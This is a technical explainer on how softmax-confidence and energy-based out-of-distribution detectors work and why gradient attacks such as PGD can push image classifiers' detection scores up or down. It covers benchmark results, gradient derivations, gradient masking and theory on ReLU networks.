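# Why softmax and energy confidence scores share the adversarial brittleness of their classifiers

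## Softmax confidence, energy scores and what it means to attack them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes and have no output for "none of these". A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will assign a photograph of a house number to one of the ten, sometimes with near-total confidence. A detector computes a number for each input, compares it with a threshold and flags the inputs that fall on the wrong side. The system can then switch to a cautious fallback or hand the case to a person. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes this use in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

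*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. For image classifiers it uses a simpler working rule, under which an image is OOD if its true label is missing from the classifier's list. For a classifier of animals, a car is OOD, but a blurry dog is in-distribution (ID), however unlike the training photographs it looks. The benchmark also separates near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD ones. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the near group includes pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples. The far group includes handwritten digits, textures and house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

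### From pixels to logits

An image classifier of the usual kind has two unequal parts. The first is a deep stack of layers that turns the pixels of an image x into features, a list h(x) of some hundreds or thousands of numbers that rise and fall with patterns in the image. The second is a single linear layer. For each class k it multiplies every feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

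z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

The results z_1 to z_K, one per class, are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the class with the largest one is the prediction. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Softmax confidence therefore depends on the gaps between logits and not on their overall level, which is the main difference between it and the energy score.

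### Two scores from one set of logits

Both scores are post-hoc, meaning they can be computed from a trained classifier without changing it. *SABRE* (2026) notes that post-hoc detectors avoid the cost and instability of retraining because they work on a frozen model. The classifier's accuracy also stays the same, since its weights don't change.

Softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the older of the two:

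softmax confidence = the largest of p_1, …, p_K

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed softmax confidence as a detector but warned that the number means little in isolation. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which grows so fast that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially. The score was still useful because real digits tended to receive even higher confidence than noise, and a detector only needs the two groups to differ.

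The energy score keeps the denominator of the softmax and takes its logarithm:

energy score = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) took the name "energy" from physics. Its free energy has a minus sign and a temperature T that rescales the logits, and it is low for familiar data. Throughout, "energy score" means the negative of that quantity at T = 1, so a higher value means more in-distribution, as it does for softmax confidence. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000 and found that higher ones made in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs harder to tell apart. They argued that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs and softmax confidence does not, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the practical difference.

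In the three-class example the energy score is 4.07, just above the largest logit. Adding 3 to every logit raises it to 7.07 and leaves softmax confidence at 93.6%. In general the energy score behaves like a smoothed maximum: it is never below the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than log K, about 2.3 for ten classes. A short identity links the two scores:

log(softmax confidence) = largest logit − energy score

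Liu and colleagues illustrated the consequence with two images and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One image came from CIFAR-10 and the other was a house number from SVHN. Their softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, too close for any sensible threshold to separate, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity above, the largest logit must have been about 11.2 for the CIFAR-10 image and about 7.1 for the house number. Both softmax confidences were near 1 because in each case one logit was much larger than the other nine. The energy score also preserves the difference in absolute size between the two images' largest logits.

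A third score, the maximum logit, is the largest z_k. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it because softmax confidence degrades when a classifier has many similar classes. The classifier may split its probability for a photograph of a dog among several breeds, giving the photograph a low score even though nothing about it is unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10, which has ten well-separated classes, the two scores differed by only 0.14 percentage points of AUROC, a measure of ranking quality. On Places365, which has 365 scene categories, the maximum logit was ahead by almost ten points. The energy score is a smoothed version of the maximum logit, so the two tend to rise and fall together.

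### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold and rejects every input that scores below it. A higher threshold rejects more OOD inputs but also more ID ones. Engineers usually set it from ID data alone, because they cannot know in advance which OOD inputs will arrive. A common choice is the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel favoured it partly because it is easy to interpret as the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. A value below 50% means that OOD inputs typically score higher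 than ID ones, which is unusual on ordinary data but common under attack.

Liu and colleagues compared the scores on a WideResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using six OOD datasets. The table gives the average across all six and the results for three of them, in percent.

| OOD dataset | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Crop (scenes) | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
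| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| Average of six | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

Replacing softmax confidence with energy lowered the average FPR95 by 18 points, a large gain for a one-line code change. About a third of the OOD images were accepted as ID with energy, compared with about half with softmax confidence. The average AUROC rose by less than one point, and it fell on SVHN and Textures. The gains differ because FPR95 measures errors only at the threshold that rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, where energy helped on every dataset, while AUROC also depends on how well a score separates ID from OOD images at other thresholds. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, both scores did much worse, and energy lowered the average FPR95 only from 80.41% to 73.60%.

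These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues later tested nearly 40 methods and found that none was best across datasets. Softmax confidence and energy are still used, however. *SABRE* lists softmax confidence as the most cited post-hoc detector. *TriScore* (2026) builds a new detector around the energy formula and notes that energy often beats softmax confidence at large scale because it preserves the size of the logits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies both scores to the same trained classifier of plant diseases.

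### Attacks in two directions

None of these tests includes an attacker trying to defeat the detector. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error, assume an attacker is present. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, and no pixel value may change by more than the perturbation budget ε, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, though some attacks use only ε = 1/255.

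The perturbation budget keeps the change hard to see and ensures that the correct answer stays the same. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) requires a perturbation small enough that the image keeps both its meaning and its status as in- or out-of-distribution. For example, a stop sign with faint noise is still a stop sign and still in-distribution. Without this requirement, one could defend a detector that rejected the noisy sign by arguing that the image really had become abnormal.

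To find δ, researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack available to someone who works from gradients alone. The gradient of the score S with respect to the pixels gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises S. PGD moves every pixel a small step α in its direction, pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to the edge, and repeats:

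x ← project(x + α · sign(∇S(x)))

Changing the plus sign to a minus makes the same procedure lower the score. Mądry and colleagues wrote the method for the classification loss. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) notes that attacks on detectors replace the gradient of that loss with the gradient of the OOD score. The rest of the method is unchanged. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses a typical set-up, in which the attacker takes 40 steps of half a brightness level each. These attacks require access to the network's weights. PGD may not find the worst perturbation within the budget, so a measured failure rate is a lower bound on the true one.

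A detector can err in two ways, and there is an attack for each. A score-raising attack makes an OOD input pass as in-distribution. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the input is a roadside mailbox. Unperturbed, it gets a low score and the system sets it aside. After the attack, the detector accepts it, the classifier can only label it as one of the signs on its list, and the car responds to a stop sign that does not exist. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe a case in which the missing warning itself causes the harm. An attacker alters a vehicle's camera feed so that dense fog registers as normal driving conditions, and the car fails to slow down.

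A score-lowering attack alters an ID input so that the detector rejects it. For example, the detector may reject a real stop sign that the classifier would have recognised, preventing the car from acting on it. On a clear road, the same attack can trigger needless braking or a change of route. Most earlier work had looked only at score-raising attacks, and Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to study score-lowering ones. Experiments may attack the ID images, the OOD images or both. Attacking both is the harder test because AUROC compares the two groups' scores, and the attacker can push them towards each other, which in effect doubles the perturbation budget.

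Both attacks differ in goal from the classic label attack, which aims only to change the predicted class. Changing the label requires another logit to overtake the largest one, but pushing the largest logit higher can be enough to raise a detection score while leaving the prediction unchanged.

An out-of-distribution detector can fail on the same kind of perturbation as the classifier it protects. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) drove the AUROC of both the softmax and energy scores below 4% on CIFAR-10 with a score-raising attack at ε = 8/255. One might have expected a detector to hold up better than its classifier, because it judges whether an input is familiar rather than which class it belongs to. It might even have caught adversarial images, since noise computed pixel by pixel is hardly typical of the training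 data.

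## How a change in the pixels reaches each score

Softmax confidence and the energy score depend on the pixels only through the logits, the same numbers that determine the label, so neither detector has its own access to the image. A pixel change first changes the logits, and the score formula then turns the new logits into a new score. The classifier and both detectors share the first step. A few lines of calculus describe the second step and show how closely an attack on a score resembles an attack on the label.

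### The gradients

Let J be the matrix of logit derivatives, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. The entry in row k and column i is the rate at which the logit z_k changes with pixel value i, so row k is the gradient ∇z_k.

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_1) to exp(z_K). Its derivative with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by that sum, which is the softmax probability p_k. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the pixels is

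∇(energy score) = p_1∇z_1 + … + p_K∇z_K = Jᵀp

where p is the list of softmax probabilities and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. This is a weighted average of the logit gradients, with weights that add up to 1. If the classifier gives one class 99% of the probability, the average is almost exactly the gradient of that class's logit.

Log softmax confidence equals the largest logit minus the energy score. If m is the predicted class, then

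∇(log softmax confidence) = ∇z_m − Jᵀp = Jᵀ(e_m − p)

where e_m is a list with a 1 in position m and zeros elsewhere. The weights now add up to 0, so a pixel change that raises every logit equally has no effect on confidence. Using the logarithm makes no difference to the attack, because it rescales the gradient by a positive number and PGD uses only the signs.

The remaining gradient is that of cross-entropy, the loss on which most classifiers train. For an image with label y it is −log p_y, or the energy score minus z_y, and its gradient is

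∇(cross-entropy for y) = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wrote out the same formula to explain why some attacks on classifiers fail. This problem also affects attacks on softmax confidence.

### Raising confidence is a classification attack

When y is the predicted class m, the last two gradients are exact opposites. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class and lowers its cross-entropy until the classifier predicts it. Raising log confidence is therefore a targeted attack towards the class the classifier already predicts, so the attacker doesn't have to cross a decision boundary.

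An attack that lowers log confidence raises the cross-entropy for the predicted class, as an ordinary untargeted attack does to push an image away from its current label. The two attacks differ only once the image reaches the decision boundary. Beyond it, another class has the largest logit, and pushing further in the same direction can make the classifier confident again, now in the wrong class, so an attacker who wants low confidence has to stop near the boundary.

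Stoica and colleagues describe two detectors that use this gradient. ODIN nudges each image towards higher confidence before scoring it, because confidence tends to rise more for in-distribution images. PRO takes several steps towards lower confidence, because confidence tends to fall more for out-of-distribution images. Stoica and colleagues found that each method defends against attacks in one direction but remains vulnerable to attacks in the other.

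The energy score is also part of the label attack, because cross-entropy is the energy score minus z_y, the logit of the true class. An attacker who raises cross-entropy therefore lowers z_y and raises the energy score at the same time. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested whether raising the energy score matters to the attack. Their classifier got 94.39% of CIFAR-10 images right without an attack. At ε = 8/255, the full cross-entropy attack reduced this to 0.12%, and an attack that only lowered z_y reduced it to 0.11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 78.54% to 0.08% and 0.10% respectively.

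For a confident and correct prediction, Jᵀp is nearly the gradient of the true class's logit, so the first step of an attack that lowers the energy score is almost the same as the first step of the single-logit attack. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy, not detection, but their result shows that small perturbations can lower the logit that dominates the energy score.

### How far each score can move

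Suppose a perturbation changes no logit by more than c. Each exponential in the energy score then grows or shrinks by a factor of at most exp(c), and so does their sum. Taking the logarithm gives the bound:

change in energy score ≤ c

Log confidence is the difference between the largest logit and the energy score. Each of these moves by at most c, so

change in log softmax confidence ≤ 2c

The energy score reaches its bound when all the logits shift by c in the same direction. Log confidence comes close to its bound only if the largest logit rises by c, the others fall by c, and the initial confidence is low. At a confidence of 0.99, log confidence is already about −0.01, and it cannot rise above 0.

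Liu and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 photograph with an image of a house number, whose energy score was 4.08 lower. To close the gap, an attacker must raise at least one of the house number's logits by 4.08 or more. Raising the largest logit by about that much is enough, whatever happens to the other nine. The two images already had nearly the same softmax confidence, so an attacker would hardly need to change it.

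The large swings in both scores under attack must come from J, whose size depends on the layers below, rather than from either formula, because both scores would be stable if no permitted perturbation could move the logits much. However, large changes in the logits don't always change the scores. If an attacker swaps the values of the two largest logits, the label changes but confidence and energy stay the same.

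### Three sets of logits

Suppose a three-class classifier outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0.5. An attacker might widen the gap between the first logit and the other two, giving 6, 0 and −0.5, or add 4 to all three, giving 6, 5 and 4.5. The table shows both scores in each case and the weights their gradients place on the three rows of J.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Weights, energy | Weights, log confidence |
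|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.629 | 2.46 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 | 0.371, −0.231, −0.140 |
| 6, 0, −0.5 | 0.996 | 6.00 | 0.996, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.004, −0.002, −0.001 |
| 6, 5, 4.5 | 0.629 | 6.46 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 | 0.371, −0.231, −0.140 |

Widening the gaps raises both scores. No logit changes by more than 4, and the energy score rises by 3.54, close to its bound of 4. Log confidence rises by only 0.46, far below its bound of 8, because confidence cannot exceed 1.

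The common shift leaves confidence at 0.629 but raises the energy score by exactly 4, making it higher than in the second row, where the classifier is almost certain of its answer. An energy detector with a threshold of 6.2 would accept the ambiguous input and reject the clear one. An attacker can therefore defeat the energy score without changing the softmax confidence.

### What training leaves open

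Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit does not change it, even if that number differs from one image to the next. If we add c(x) to every logit of a trained classifier, where c(x) is any function of the image, such as ten times its average brightness, then its predictions, confidence and training loss stay the same, but its energy score rises by c(x). The training loss therefore cannot determine the energy score of each image.

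Measurements by Zhu and colleagues support this. They trained a classifier on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and recorded how each parameter update changed the logit of the correct class and the energy score. The updates consistently raised the logit, but their effect on the energy score fluctuated around zero. They concluded that classification training does not optimise the energy score well.

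The shared level of the logits depends partly on the final layer's random initial weights. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) studied how symmetries of the loss constrain training. Adding the same number to all the final-layer weights that connect one feature to the classes shifts all the logits together and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss gradients for these weights must sum to zero. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the sum of these weights therefore keeps its initial value. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) argues that the general link between symmetries and conserved quantities is more nuanced than such frameworks suggest, but the softmax case doesn't rely on the general theorem, because updates that sum to zero leave the sum of the weights unchanged.

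The average logit of an image is its features multiplied by these sums, divided by K, plus a constant. In the idealised case, random initialisation fixes the sums, and training changes only the features they multiply. In practice, engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This pulls the sums towards zero, so the average logit becomes nearly the same for all inputs.

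This has a consequence for the energy score, because log p_k is z_k minus the energy score. Averaging over the classes gives

energy score = average logit − average of log p_k

If the average logit is nearly constant, the softmax probabilities almost completely determine the energy score, which is then high when the losing classes have very small probabilities. Softmax confidence barely changes when a losing class's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the logarithm of that probability, on which the energy score depends, changes much more. This could explain why energy often separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than confidence does, even though the training loss does not determine its level.

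### Does the energy score measure density?

Liu and colleagues offered a different explanation. In the conclusion of their paper, Liu and colleagues call energy scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs", meaning that familiar kinds of images should score higher because they are more probable. Their argument starts from a standard way of turning an energy into a probability density:

density of x = exp(energy score of x) / Z

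Z is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1 over all possible images. Taking logarithms gives log density = energy score − log Z. Z is the same for every image, so ranking images by energy score gives the same order as ranking them by density. Log confidence contains an additional term, z_m, which varies between images, and Liu and colleagues concluded that confidence is a biased score.

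The algebra is correct, but the logits define its density, and nothing in the argument connects that density with the distribution that produced the training images. Almost any function of an image could replace the energy score in the first line and be "aligned" with a density in the same sense. In the brightness example, the original classifier and its shifted copy have the same training loss but define different densities, and at most one can be the density of the data.

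Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) introduced this reading of a classifier in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They described the common shift as an extra degree of freedom in the logits and used it to define a density. They recognized that cross-entropy alone does not fit this density to the data, so they added a second term to the training loss. At each step their method, called JEM, generates artificial images by starting from noise or earlier samples and moving uphill on the energy score with some added randomness. It then raises the score of real images and lowers that of the artificial ones. Training was slow and regularly diverged.

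Later papers differ on the claim. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats it almost word for word as a reason to build on the energy score. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) says only that energy would "ideally" be equivalent to the density. It also analyses the version in which Liu and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on a set of outlier images. This training does fix the level of the energy score, but the optimal score is a linear function of the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the outlier set. That probability depends on which outliers the engineers chose.

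Yixuan Li, a co-author of the energy paper, later withdrew the general claim. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) state that the energy score of unconstrained logits "does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood". They instead train a network whose features all have length 1, and assume that each class forms a cluster of a specific shape on the unit sphere. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the summed exponentials equals the log density of the features, up to a constant. On ImageNet, their method reduced the average FPR95 on far-OOD images from 38.39% for ordinary energy to 15.27%. The method requires retraining, so it does not support the claim for a classifier that is already trained, and it estimates the density of the features, not the pixels.

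Density also explains the detection results poorly. The table combines AUROC percentages from Grathwohl and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Glow is a generative model that learns a density directly, and CelebA is a dataset of faces.

| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 91 | 87 | 78 |
| JEM, log density (its energy score) | 67 | 67 | 75 |
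| JEM, softmax confidence | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| Glow, log density | 5 | 55 | 57 |

The energy score worked better in the ordinary classifier than in JEM, whose training pushed it towards the data density. Within JEM, softmax confidence outperformed the density on all three datasets. Glow gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs in about 95% of comparisons. A high density is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good detection on these images. The improvements that Liu and colleagues measured on ordinary data still hold, but no theorem supports them.

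Because the energy score's gradient is Jᵀp, an attacker can raise the score by finding pixels that raise the leading logit. The image doesn't have to become more typical of the training data, although the density reading suggests that it must. Grathwohl and colleagues tried the length of this gradient as a detection score, treating a steep gradient as a sign of unfamiliarity. In JEM it reached an AUROC of 83% on SVHN and 82% on CIFAR-100, so the energy score tended to change faster around unfamiliar images, which are the images that a score-raising attack starts from.

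### Why a vanishing gradient is not protection

The gradient of log confidence shrinks to zero as confidence approaches 1, which can look like a defence. This happens because its weight on the leading class is 1 − p_m and its other weights sum to −(1 − p_m). In the three-class example, widening the gaps reduces the leading weight from 0.371 to 0.004, a factor of about 94.

Dividing each set of weights by its own 1 − p_m gives 1, −0.62 and −0.38 in both cases, so with the same J the two gradients point in the same direction. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so in exact arithmetic it takes the same step despite the shrinkage.

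Computers round, however, and in the usual 32-bit format they store p_m as exactly 1 once the largest logit leads the others by about 17. At a lead of roughly 100, the other probabilities become exactly 0 and so does the computed gradient. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the attack fails even if a successful perturbation lies within the budget.

Researchers have mistaken vanishing gradients for robustness more than once. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) examined networks trained by distillation, a supposed defence that had withstood existing attacks. The gradients were so small that they rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax stopped the gradients from vanishing, so the attack could make progress again. Computing gradients directly from the logits also avoids the problem, but the paper warns that this creates new ones. *Comment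 on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) found the same problem in networks designed to saturate. A simple correction to the gradient estimate made the attacks succeed, and the comment adds that attacks that use no gradients may work too.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a single CIFAR-10 classifier from an earlier paper. They ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 and divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing by a constant never changes which logit is largest, so all four versions make identical decisions and have identical adversarial examples. With the original logits almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate, and lower, estimate of robustness. As a general remedy they proposed a loss that neither shifting nor rescaling the logits can change:

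−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Rounding distorts the gradient even before it reaches zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the relative error can grow as 1 − p_m shrinks, so some of the signs that PGD relies on may be wrong. They rescale the logits at every step according to the gap between the top two. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this produced stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy and several alternatives, including Croce and Hein's loss.

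For detectors, rounding in the softmax gradient mainly affects attacks that lower softmax confidence, because they start from ID images that the classifier already labels with near certainty, where the score is nearly flat. An attack that raises the score reaches this flat region only after it has succeeded. The energy score has no such region, because the weights in its gradient always add up to 1 and the gradient approaches that of the leading logit as confidence rises. A test that uses the raw softmax gradient can therefore make softmax confidence look more robust than energy when the only difference is rounding.

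## Why ReLU networks turn small input changes into large logits

How far an attacker can move the logits, and with them both scores, depends on the size of the entries of J (the matrix of logit derivatives) and how much they change with the image. J has a simple structure in many image classifiers because they apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU) between layers of weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

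### Linear regions

Each hidden unit of such a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU to the sum. For a given image the unit is either on, passing the sum along, or off, giving zero. While no unit switches, ReLU only multiplies each sum by 1 or 0, and the whole network reduces to one linear formula:

z(x) = Vx + a, with V = W_(L+1) D_L W_L … D_1 W_1

Here W_l holds the weights of layer l, and D_l is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. A linear region is a set of images on which this formula stays the same. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes each region as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with at most one face per hidden unit. Finitely many of these regions fill the input space. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling keep this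 structure because they are linear or piecewise linear.

A toy network from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, shows the regions at work. It takes a loan applicant's age and income, in thousands of dollars a year, and has two outputs:

first output = ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3)

second output = ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

Suppose an applicant's income rises steadily from 30 at age 20 to 50 at age 30. The path crosses three regions, and a unit switches on or off at each border between them.

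| Age | Income | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 |
| 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

Between neighbouring rows, both outputs change at a constant rate. Real networks have far more of these linear regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur traced straight lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 photographs and counted about 2,600 regions per line in the smallest of three networks and about 14,000 in the largest.

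Inside a region, V equals the matrix J, so a perturbation δ that keeps the input in the region changes the logits by exactly Vδ, and each logit behaves like the output of a linear classifier.

### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too linear. Take a linear output w · x with d pixel values. The most damaging perturbation within the budget ε moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

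w · (x + δ) = w · x + ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|)

If the weights have average size m, the output shifts by ε × m × d. Larger images have more pixels contributing to this shift, even though the limit ε on each pixel stays the same.

Let every weight be 1/√d or −1/√d, so their squares sum to 1. Their absolute values then sum to √d, and the shift is ε√d. The table gives this shift for ε = 8/255 at two common image sizes. The last column gives the typical shift if each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random.

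| Colour image | d | Shift, signs matched to weights | Typical shift, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.03 |

Random changes mostly cancel, and their typical total stays at ε whatever the number of pixels. A network can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail under an attack that changes no pixel by more than the noise did. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained maxout networks, which are also piecewise linear, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of digits attacked at ε = 0.25. Adding random noise to the training images reduced this only to 86.2%, while training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

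How much this shift affects a detector depends on its size relative to the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The energy gap between Liu and colleagues' two images is 4.08. To close it at ε = 8/255 without leaving the linear region, an attacker needs a logit whose derivatives average about 0.042 in absolute value, only 2.3 times the weight size in the 32 × 32 example.

The linear argument also led to a fast attack. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Because logistic regression is linear, this is the strongest possible attack on it that changes no pixel by more than ε. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error of a classifier that separates threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. On deep networks the method is an approximation, but at ε = 0.1 it made a convolutional network misclassify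 87.15% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong class. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit steadily along the attack direction, its ten logits changed in a visibly piecewise linear way.

They thought these results reflected a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to small input changes. Engineers choose ReLU partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and they tune networks with curved activations, such as sigmoids, to stay mostly in their linear range for the same reason.

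### Theorems about random networks

A perturbation may cross many regions, so linearity inside each one explains a large change in the logits only if the slope also stays similar from one region to the next, at least along the attacker's path. Several theorems prove this similarity for networks with random weights, as they are before training.

These theorems mostly concern a network with a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The weights are Gaussian, scaled so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. If we scale the image to length √d, so that a typical pixel value is about 1, the following hold with high probability:

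- The output f(x) is no larger than some constant.
- The gradient ∇f(x) is no shorter than some constant.
- The gradient hardly changes within a distance much larger than the ratio of the two.

Moving x a distance of about |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient, in the direction that reduces |f(x)|, then brings the output to zero, and moving it slightly further flips the class. This distance stays constant as the number of input values d grows, while the image has length √d, so the relative size of the perturbation is proportional to 1/√d. If the constant is 1, the perturbation is 1.8% of the image's length for a 32 × 32 colour image and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 one.

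In a ReLU network without constant terms, f(x) equals ∇f(x) · x exactly. This product stays small even though x is long, because the image barely lines up with the gradient, as two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. An attacker, however, can choose a perturbation that lines up perfectly with the gradient.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, allowed much wider hidden layers and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. They explain that the function may be very complicated over distances comparable to the length of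 the image vector but is essentially linear over much shorter ones. For ReLU, they could replace the gradient with a fixed direction that does not depend on the image.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They also showed that it does not hold for unlimited depth, because sufficiently deep random ReLU networks compute an almost constant function, whose output an attacker can barely change.

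The brittleness does not depend on ReLU, so replacing it with a smooth activation is no defence against small perturbations. Bubeck and colleagues also proved their theorem for smooth activations, and Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved it for almost any activation and without an upper limit on width. Their proof requires the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reached the same 1/√d scale for convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers. Their proof covers smooth variants of ReLU but not ReLU itself, for which they conjecture the same result.

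The theorems concern the sign of an output, not a detection score, but the same reasoning applies to a logit. Where the function is nearly linear, a step up the gradient raises the output by about as much as an equal step down lowers it. The attacker can therefore raise or lower a logit by about as much as it normally varies between images.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves this behaviour, and the evidence on trained networks is more limited. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate odd from even digits, with every image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem about trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it covers only training sets of up to about √d examples, or 55 for CIFAR-10-sized images.

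### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the growth argument leaves out the original output w · x, which also grows in proportion to d if the pixels and weights keep the same distributions as images get larger. The ratio of the shift to the output then stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbations that fooled them on 99% of the digits had lengths of 4.6 and 31, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack despite having fifty times as many pixels.

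This result and the random-network theorems differ in how well the weights line up with the image. In an enlarged digit, the weights still follow the strokes, so the pixels' contributions to w · x add up, just as those of the attacker's changes do. In a random network, the weights have no relation to the image, so the contributions mostly cancel and the output stays small. A trained network is probably in between, and the number of pixels alone does not determine how vulnerable it is.

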